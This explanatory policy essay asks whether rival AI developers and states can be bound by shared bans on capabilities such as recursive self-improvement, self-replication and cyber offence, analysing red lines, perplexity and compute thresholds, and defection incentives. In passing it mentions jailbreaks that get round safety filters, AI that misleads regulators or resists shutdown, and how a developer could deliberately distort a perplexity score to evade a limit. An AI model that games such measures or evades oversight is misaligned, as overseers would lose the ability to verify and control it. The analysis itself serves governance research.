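# Shared bans on dangerous AI capabilities: can they bind rival companies and states?

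## What it means for a ban to bind

A capability ban is a rule that no party may build or run an AI system able to do a specified thing, whatever the purpose. It goes further than a rule about use, such as one against AI that launches weapons without human approval, which leaves everyone free to build the underlying model. Companies and governments that compete over AI have begun to discuss capability bans because some capabilities may endanger everybody, including the party that gets them first. But the same capabilities could also be very valuable to that party, and there is no authority above rival states to make them keep a promise.

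Suppose two rival developers, one American and one Chinese, and their governments are weighing a ban on AI that can carry out AI research without people. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without humans driving each step. Nobody has such a system yet, but Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, warned in *When AI builds itself* that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A weaker form already exists. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

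The ban would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few developers can build them, largely because they need so much compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats large-scale compute use as thousands of AI chips working for several months. At that scale, a ban would have few parties.

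The two developers' aims differ in part from their governments'. A developer cares about sales, investors and its nearest competitor, which is often in the same country. Its government cares about security and about its lead over foreign states. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reported, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models on national security grounds. The company lost customers to serve the government's aim. A government may therefore sign a ban that its own developers have reason to evade. A developer may also favour a ban that its government will not sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, whereas President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist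 regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Defection means breaking a ban, openly or in secret, while others keep it. Verification means checking that another party is keeping the ban. The two are connected. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

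### Three senses of "binding"

An agreement can be binding in three senses, and a ban can bind in any one of them without binding in the other two. The law may oblige the parties to keep it. Each party may keep it because doing so is in its own interest, even with no higher authority to compel it. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement. Or breaking it may be physically hard because a party lacks the chips, materials or access it would need.

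The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, legally bound the major naval powers to limits on their warships. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, as did an Italian cruiser, and that two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000. Despite the legal duty, the governments evidently thought the extra tonnage worth having, and their shipyards were able to build the heavier ships.

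Polluters can also show restraint without a treaty duty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, when the treaty did not yet require them. Downs and colleagues cite research concluding that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were prepared to make voluntarily.

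American export controls on AI chips are the nearest example of a physical limit that rests on neither law nor self-interest. Chinese developers never agreed to do without the best processors, and they would gain from having them. The most advanced processor they can buy under an approved licence is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The controls limit compute directly and capabilities only indirectly, and the limit may weaken with time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind. Parties could also agree to a physical limit. Baker and colleagues discuss security features inside AI chips that might double as enforcement tools, where several parties would have to approve any enforcement action. They expect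 such hardware to remain open to circumvention until research on it is much further along.

Which sense matters most depends on the party. A government can fine or close a company that breaks its law, so a legal duty may be enough to bind the two developers if their governments want to enforce it. The governments face no comparable authority. A treaty between them usefully defines what counts as a breach, but they will keep it only if doing so is in their own interest or physical obstacles make a breach difficult.

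### How the parties' goals differ

Whether keeping a ban pays depends on what each party wants, and the four parties can differ in at least four ways.

Rival companies and states may value winning differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) analyses the belief that the first state to control sufficiently powerful AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take control over all others. A government that believes this thinks it might lose everything under a ban. A government that expects laggards to catch up sees the prize as a head start of some months, and a company may think mainly of market share. As long as the prize is limited, an agreement can accommodate the difference through side payments, meaning money, technology or access that the others give to the party with more to lose. When a party believes that its survival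 is at stake, no side payment is large enough. Amodei comes near this position when he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of the race could dominate the losers.

Parties that have read the same evidence may also estimate the danger differently. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei would slow down, while he himself would stop the car. Similar disagreement exists in China. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the Communist Party's theory journal warned in November of an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival, while the developer Zhipu wants its next model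 to be "fully self-training".

This kind of disagreement is probably the easiest to accommodate. New evidence can narrow it, and in the meantime the parties can agree to a ban that takes effect only if agreed tests show a stated danger. A party that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by signing, because it expects the ban never to take effect, while a party that fears the danger is protected in the cases it worries about. The condition has to be evidence of danger, however. If the capability itself triggered the ban, the sceptical party would expect to have to stop soon, just as it began to profit.

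Differences in how much the parties value the future are harder to deal with. A developer that needs new investment this year may care little about a benefit ten years away, and a government facing an election may care as little. Economists measure this with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps for each period of delay. At 0.95, the figure in an example by Downs and colleagues, a benefit of 100 that arrives after ten periods is worth about 60 today. At 0.7 it is worth less than 3, so even a small immediate gain from cheating outweighs it. Negotiators can help by providing some benefits sooner, such as access to shared safety research, but they can do little for a party that expects to be bankrupt or out of office before the benefits arrive.

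The last difference is whether the parties judge a ban by absolute gains (whether it leaves them better off) or relative gains (whether it leaves them better off than their rivals). Bessent's remarks suggest some concern with relative gains. According to TechRadar, he argued that American laboratories must preserve their technological advantage even as the two countries agreed on military safeguards.

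Some concern with relative position makes it more important to divide a ban's gains evenly. Suppose that unrestrained competition gives each state 2 units of benefit, while a ban gives state A 3 units and state B 5. If A looks only at its own benefit, it signs. Now suppose A subtracts a fraction *w* of B's benefit from its own. The ban is then worth 3 − 5*w* to A and competition is worth 2 − 2*w*, so A signs only if *w* is below one third. If B transfers one unit to A, each state has 4, and both prefer the ban at any *w* below 1. At *w* = 1, each state cares only about the gap between them, so anything that improves one state's position worsens the other's by the same amount. No division of the gains can then make both better off, and agreement is impossible unless the parties also share a fear that outweighs the rivalry.

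Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that an actor in a race has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. Such an actor might support a ban only to slow its competitors, and sign it intending to defect.

### Compliance and depth

Downs and colleagues explain why it may be a mistake to call the ban a success even if the four parties sign it and nobody has found a breach after five years.

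Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were criticizing what they call the managerial school, a group of political scientists and legal scholars that included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The school had found that states generally keep their treaties with very little enforcement. It concluded that breaches mostly result from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help are better remedies than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom largely accept that states keep their treaties, but they argue that states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to see broken. They give the example of a school board member who has helped cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts the wrong notes, finds equally few in both places and decides that rehearsals are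 useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. One can estimate it by comparing the treaty's limits with the situation at signing, or with the trend before it. The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow by this measure, because both governments could comply and still arm much as they had planned. The interim agreement of 1972 froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it allowed the Soviet Union to finish those under construction. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

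Deeper agreements also increase the temptation to cheat. In a model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent, Downs and colleagues calculate that the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty cutting tariffs by 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs assumed in the model, so the only result that carries over to AI is that a ban needs stronger enforcement when it requires its members to give up more.

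Two arms treaties appear to be exceptions. The agreement on intermediate-range missiles (INF) eliminated a whole class of weapons, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, though neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can tell how far the treaties moved Moscow from what it would have done anyway. This is plausible for START, signed in 1991, but less so for INF, signed in 1987. The concept also has a weakness, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty and each side of the argument can adjust its guess.

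Even so, depth leads to a better test of a ban than compliance does: whether the ban changes what a party would otherwise do. The answer can differ between parties. A ban on self-improving AI would change a great deal for the leading developer but nothing for one that could not build it anyway. The answer also depends on what the parties were already doing. Freezing missile launchers changed little because construction had nearly stopped, while freezing frontier AI at its present level would be a deep commitment because the leading developers are all moving beyond it. A ban can also pass this test despite some breaches. Some cruisers exceeded the Washington treaty's limits, but that does not prove that the navies of the 1920s would have been no larger without the treaty.

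A promise Anthropic made in November 2026 shows how hard the test is to apply. The company said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving future ones. The Straits Times noted that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The promise delays this research by two weeks per model if Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have used the model at once, but it changes nothing if the company would have spent those weeks on safety checks anyway. Häggström, who assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Six such waits add up to 84 days.

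The public record up to early December 2026 shows no binding international ban on a frontier AI capability. By September, 22 political leaders had endorsed a call to control frontier AI, but it creates no obligations and lacks American and Chinese signatures, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A UN summit in Barbados in November only asked states to begin discussing a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes American and British bills against superintelligent AI, but these are national proposals.

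For a shared ban to change conduct among parties with different goals, most of the following would have to be true:

- Rivals read the forbidden line in the same way and can tell when a system has crossed it.
- Each party expects to do better by keeping the ban than by breaking it.
- The others discover a breach before the violator completes a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability.
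- They are then able and willing to impose a cost greater than the violator's gain.
- Parties can make their promises credible in advance, by arrangements that make a later breach costly or impossible for themselves.
- Each party can make its restraint depend on the restraint of the others.
- Followers as well as leaders gain from joining, and outsiders, the companies and states that have not joined, cannot simply take over the lead.

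## Drawing a line that rivals read the same way

A ban on self-improving AI would soon break down if the American and Chinese developers understood it to forbid different things. Advocates of AI "red lines", limits that the parties declare nobody may ever cross, use the term for rules about what a system can do, what it does, what people do with it, or a measurable proxy for its abilities. A developer can follow one of these rules while breaking another.

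In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing proposed a capability ban. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model with that ability would break the rule even if it never attacked anyone.

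*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes existing rules on how models behave and on how people use them. China requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. A model can comply even if it is capable of writing that content, as long as it doesn't. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act restricts what people do with AI. It bans subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, indiscriminate biometric categorisation (sorting people by features such as their faces), public social scoring, and certain kinds of real-time biometric identification at a distance. A company may still build a good face-recognition model and sell it for other purposes.

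A proxy threshold applies to something inspectors can count. The Beijing scientists asked governments to register training runs above a certain amount of compute. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a stricter version, in which the United States and China would prohibit any run above an agreed amount of compute unless the developer declares it and accepts monitoring.

### What the existing proposals would forbid

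The Beijing statement, agreed on by scientists rather than governments, contains five red lines. Besides the one on cyberattacks, it would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, or to unduly increase their own power and influence. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

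The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has broader support. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which began on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. By July 2026, it had more than 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The individual signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. OpenAI and Anthropic have not signed as organisations, but Z.ai has. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is the Chinese developer that wants its next model to train itself. Its signature does not formally conflict with that plan, because the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

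It does offer examples. Some would ban uses of AI, including for mass surveillance, for nuclear launch decisions and in weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others cover what the campaign calls "behaviours", although it explains these as what AI systems can do, which is closer to a capability. These bans also apply to different stages of a model's life. The campaign would prohibit developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot immediately switch off. It would prohibit deploying systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction, and it would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of cyber-offensive agents. A developer could therefore build a model able to disrupt a power grid and still comply by keeping it under guard in its own data centre.

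The Global Call urged governments to agree on operational red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. No such agreement existed in early December. The organisers had suggested more modest steps for the end of the year, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. The Barbados summit in November produced neither. Governments could still adopt a resolution or statement in the last weeks of the year, but there is too little time left to put a working ban in place.

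### What makes a line workable

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and other researchers propose three properties for a red line in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. Clarity means the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation would do severe harm and plainly offend social norms. Universality means the line applies the same way across contexts, countries and times. They add that compliance should take real engineering effort, more than a simple filter on a model's output.

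Few lines are clear from the start, so the OECD site's article recommends marking out conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Its example is "power-seeking". An AI system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task has increased its power, but few people would call that increase undue. A more testable wording might cover any action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in future. This is still broad, because ordinary purchases of computing power could meet it.

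Rivals also need to be able to tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one from outside. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied this problem for technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises their work in terms of two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can separate military from civilian uses, and integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and economy. Arms control is most likely to succeed when the technology has few uses and they are easy to tell apart. It is least likely when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors would need to see a great deal and would learn many unrelated secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed.

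However, how easily military technology can be told apart from civilian technology can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

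Negotiators can also move the line to where both sides can tell whether it has been crossed. In 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley uses the episode to show that governments choose how much uncertainty to tolerate, and that their instruments don't determine it. The clearer line had a drawback, since it left both countries free to keep testing underground.

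### Four hard cases

Self-replication is the easiest of the hard cases to define, because copying a model to another machine and starting it there are identifiable actions. A tester can give a model access to its own files inside a sealed network and watch what it does. The benefits are also easy to keep, since companies that need many copies of a model to serve their customers can have staff authorise them. But a literal ban on models "able" to copy themselves would forbid most useful software agents, because any model that can manage files and servers can copy itself if it has its own files and the right permissions. A rule against copying without human consent is more practical, though the Beijing wording requires human approval and assistance, while the Global Call requires only authorisation. Under the Global Call's wording, an executive could authorise all future copies in a single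 order and leave the copying to the system.

Help with biological weapons comes closer to being obviously unacceptable, since the Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws the weapons themselves. Defining "help" is much harder. World Economic Forum contributors point out that the effectiveness of advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An explanation that adds nothing to a virologist's knowledge may greatly help a novice, and the Beijing wording does not specify which actors count or how large an increase in their ability is "substantial". To test the line directly, evaluators would have to compare people using the model with people working without it, on harmless stand-in tasks. Two laboratories that recruited different participants could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

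The benefits of a capability are also hard to separate from its risks. Daley, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe, gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A model that can explain how viruses spread likewise has both peaceful and harmful uses. A rule that the model must refuse requests for weapons would preserve most of the medical value. But the rule can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety filters. A model that refuses every ordinary request may still comply with a disguised one.

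Offensive cyber capability is easier to test, because evaluators can build a replica of a network and record whether the model breaks in. Deciding which result crosses the line is harder. One of the Global Call's examples is finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) systematically faster than defenders can repair them. That depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so the line is not universal. The same system could be over it in a country whose utilities repair their software slowly and under it in another.

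Finding a flaw also takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and governments want to do both. OpenAI has already seen transformative cybersecurity capabilities emerge in its models, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, so a full capability ban could require companies to withdraw existing models as well as forgo future ones. This may be why the campaign's wording concerns release rather than capability.

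Automated AI research is the hardest case, and it is the one the two developers in the running example are considering. There is no natural point at which help becomes automation. The Free Press Journal reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. A company could have one employee approve each of a system's proposals and claim that people still drive the process. The ability to write code, plan experiments and interpret results is also valuable to customers in other fields. It may help with safety too, since Pachocki expects AI to assist research on monitoring and on alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend). Zhipu's plans show that not all the parties find the capability unacceptable.

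A rule about use may therefore be more practical here than a capability ban. Anthropic's 14-day promise specifies an activity, a class of models and a period, and it does not require anyone to measure research ability. But rivals cannot easily see how Anthropic's researchers use a model inside the company.

Rules on behaviour and use are easier to define in most of these cases, but the other parties may learn of a breach only after the system, or somebody using it, has acted. If that act is the release of a pathogen, a response comes too late. A capability ban is worth the extra difficulty mainly when a single violation could cause irreversible harm.

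### Fixed lines or graded levels

In September 2026, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) argued against fixed red lines. He prefers graded levels of risk, each with a matching response.

The hard cases partly support this view. Models vary by degree in how much they can help a novice, how well they can break into networks and how much research they can automate. Under a single line, a model just below it is permissible and one just above it is intolerable, although the two may be almost identical. With a graded scale, the parties could start with notification, move on to joint testing and restrictions on release, and halt development only at the highest level. A government that would never agree to an immediate halt might accept the lower steps.

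But a scale leaves more room for dispute. Five levels have four boundaries, and each must be defined as precisely as a single red line. A party accused of reaching level four can claim to be at level three and accept the milder consequence, which is easier than denying that it did anything. Companies' ratings are already hard to compare. According to the Global Call, assessments from 2025 rated the biological misuse risk of Anthropic's newest models "medium" and that of OpenAI's "high". Readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether the models differed or only the scales did.

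Graded levels seem better suited to choosing a response than to deciding what to forbid. A capability ban needs some level at which development stops, and the parties could fix that level firmly while grading everything below it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, works roughly this way for cyber capability. Above a "critical" level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are sufficient, which a rival would hardly accept in a shared ban.

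### Perplexity and compute as measures of a limit

Because individual capabilities are hard to define, OpenAI has suggested measuring a model's general ability instead. Its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes evolving limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. It names perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared thresholds. Pachocki (2026) had made this case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

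Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, and let *N* be the number of tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *q*ᵢ

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

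The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, these three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, or about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to a first limit and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set the limit or a date.

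Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki conceded, including that developers use different test sets and training data. OpenAI measures its score on its own company code, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so rivals cannot simply repeat the test. Publishing the code would let them try, but would also let them train on the test data.

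Models also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 90 units. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 scores 0.69. A naive ban on scores below 0.7 would stop only the second model. Several people responded that adjusting for this was not hard, and dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would remove most of the difference. But rivals would have to agree on the correction before they agreed on the limit.

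Pachocki also conceded that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task that people care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model does not always get the better perplexity score, because the score also depends on confidence. On a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51 per cent every time is always correct, yet it has a log-perplexity of 0.67. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent on four questions out of five and 30 per cent on the fifth. It is wrong a fifth of the time but has a much better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.25.

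The most serious concession for a ban is that perplexity does not capture progress made after pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in steps before answering, greatly increases its capabilities without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

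The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest error a model can reach, except that it is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the minimum were 0, an improvement from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove about 3 per cent of the error that a model could still remove. If it were 0.60, the same improvement would remove 20 per cent. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in ability, so the parties could argue fiercely over differences of a few hundredths.

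A FLOP threshold has different strengths. The developer can calculate the total before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders can check part of the calculation. Daley explains that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, large-scale training is fairly distinguishable from other industrial activity. But a forbidden run is much harder to distinguish from a permitted one, since the same cluster may serve commercial products, research and military programmes.

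Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which a FLOP threshold misses even though they let developers get better results from the same compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers it a much better guide than compute alone. But perplexity is also easier to fake. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on compute and argues that a developer could deliberately worsen its model's perplexity score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be simple on a known test set, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate.

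Limits on training compute, like limits on perplexity, can miss capabilities that a model gains without further training. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by using more computation when they answer. He considers training compute a defensible measure for the near term but not a permanent one. The parties could use a FLOP threshold to identify the training runs that need scrutiny and perplexity to help decide when training must stop. They would still have to set both limits without knowing which capabilities lie beyond them, and test each finished model for dangers that neither measure detects.

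## The incentive to break a ban

Two developers can agree on exactly what a ban forbids and still break it, because either may gain by building the forbidden system while the other holds back. The strength of this temptation depends on how much each could gain and how soon its rival would respond.

### Three games for two developers

Suppose the American and the Chinese developer each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply with a ban on self-improving AI or race to build it. Each developer's payoff is *T* if it races while the other complies, *R* if both comply, *P* if both race, and *S* if it complies while the other races. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, classify such situations by how the players rank these four outcomes. The tables below use invented payoffs and list the American developer's first.

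In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer likes racing alone best, then mutual restraint, then mutual racing, and complying alone least.

| | Chinese developer complies | Chinese developer races |
|---|---|---|
| American developer complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| American developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Chinese developer complies, the American one gets 3 by complying and 5 by racing. If the Chinese developer races, the American one gets 0 by complying and 1 by racing. Racing is better for the American developer in both cases, and the Chinese developer faces the same choice. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 under a working ban.

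In a stag hunt, each developer gains more from mutual restraint than from racing alone. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | Chinese developer complies | Chinese developer races |
|---|---|---|
| American developer complies | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| American developer races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

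Breaking the ban now lowers a developer's payoff from 5 to 3, so neither wants to break it if it expects the other to comply. This is the only one of the three games where mutual restraint is stable in a single play. Mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that stops alone drops from 1 to 0. The two may end up racing just because each expects the other to.

In deadlock, both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

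| | Chinese developer complies | Chinese developer races |
|---|---|---|
| American developer complies | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| American developer races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Even developers that trust each other completely could not reach an agreement here. The ban would reduce their combined total from 6 units to 2, so neither could compensate the other for joining. Two companies that both think self-improving AI is safe and very profitable would be in this position.

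Trust matters in the stag hunt, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a rule for how much of it a developer needs. If *q* is the probability that it assigns to its rival's complying, it should comply when

*qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* > *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*

With the stag-hunt payoffs, *q* must be above one third. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, no value of *q* is high enough.

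Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation from this rule: more trust, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from complying alone, a smaller gain from cheating a compliant rival, and a worse outcome when both race. If complying alone would ruin the developer, so that *S* is −10 instead of 0, the developer in the stag hunt needs to be about 85 per cent confident that its rival will comply before it does so itself.

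A government can change several of these payoffs for companies under its control. Askell and colleagues ask why competition does not erode safety standards at drug companies, although reaching the market early is an advantage in that industry too. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make the companies bear more of the cost of failures. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 3 units for racing would make compliance the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did.

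### Repetition and the detection lag

Developers face this choice repeatedly, so each can respond to a breach. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma once per period, and a developer that discovers a breach races forever after, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. Let *L* be the detection lag, the number of periods between the start of a breach and its discovery, and let *d* be the discount factor, which is higher for a more patient developer.

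A developer that complies gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. One that cheats gets *T* for *L* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *Pd*ᴸ]/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a payoff that arrives when the breach is discovered must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. This requires *d* to be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period and at least about 0.89 if it takes six.

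These requirements are less strict than they look. If each period is a month, a six-month lag means that a government or company must value a payoff a year away at no less than a quarter of what it would be worth today. Most governments and established companies are probably that patient, though a developer that may run out of money within the year is not. With a two-year lag, the minimum rises to 71 per cent.

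Repetition cannot rescue a ban from deadlock. When *P* is larger than *R*, the right-hand side is above 1, and *d*ᴸ never is.

### A decisive prize

The condition above assumes that a cheat cannot win outright before its rival responds. Suppose instead that one period of cheating brings, with probability *p*, a decisive lead worth *W* = 20 in every later period. If the attempt fails, both developers race and get 1. As a discounted average per period, cheating is worth

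(1 − *d*)*T* + *d*[*pW* + (1 − *p*)*P*]

and complying is worth *R*. As *d* approaches 1, the immediate gain *T* ceases to matter, and the ban holds only if

*p* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*W* − *P*) = 2/19, or about 0.105

Patience alone cannot keep developers from breaking this ban, because a patient developer also values a lasting prize more. Even a developer that valued the distant future as much as the present would cheat for an 11 per cent chance of winning. At *d* = 0.9, the chance needed to make cheating worthwhile is slightly lower, about 9 per cent. Askell and colleagues anticipate this problem, noting that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a one-shot game than a repeated one.

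The limit depends heavily on how much a party values winning. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a similar model for two states whose agreement relies on security features in AI chips. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. The agreement is then stable if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (first defector's chance of winning) < 1

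Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. A state would then need a better than 74 per cent chance of winning to justify defecting. They think quick detection could make such a high chance very unlikely. By the same formula, a state that valued winning at 2 would need only a 56 per cent chance.

Their value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that wanted ever more territory and resources might value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would value it near 1. In the invented example, winning is worth almost seven times as much as mutual restraint, which is why such a small chance is enough reason to break the ban. Nobody has measured how much the American or Chinese government values winning.

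### When the prize may be a disaster

Winning may also harm a developer that cannot control what it has built. Suppose the decisive lead turns into a disaster with probability *r*, and the developer values the disaster at −20 in every later period. Winning is then worth 20 − 40*r* on average. With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, cheating is worth 4.82 − 7.2*r* per period and complying is still worth 3, so a developer complies only if it believes *r* is above about 25 per cent.

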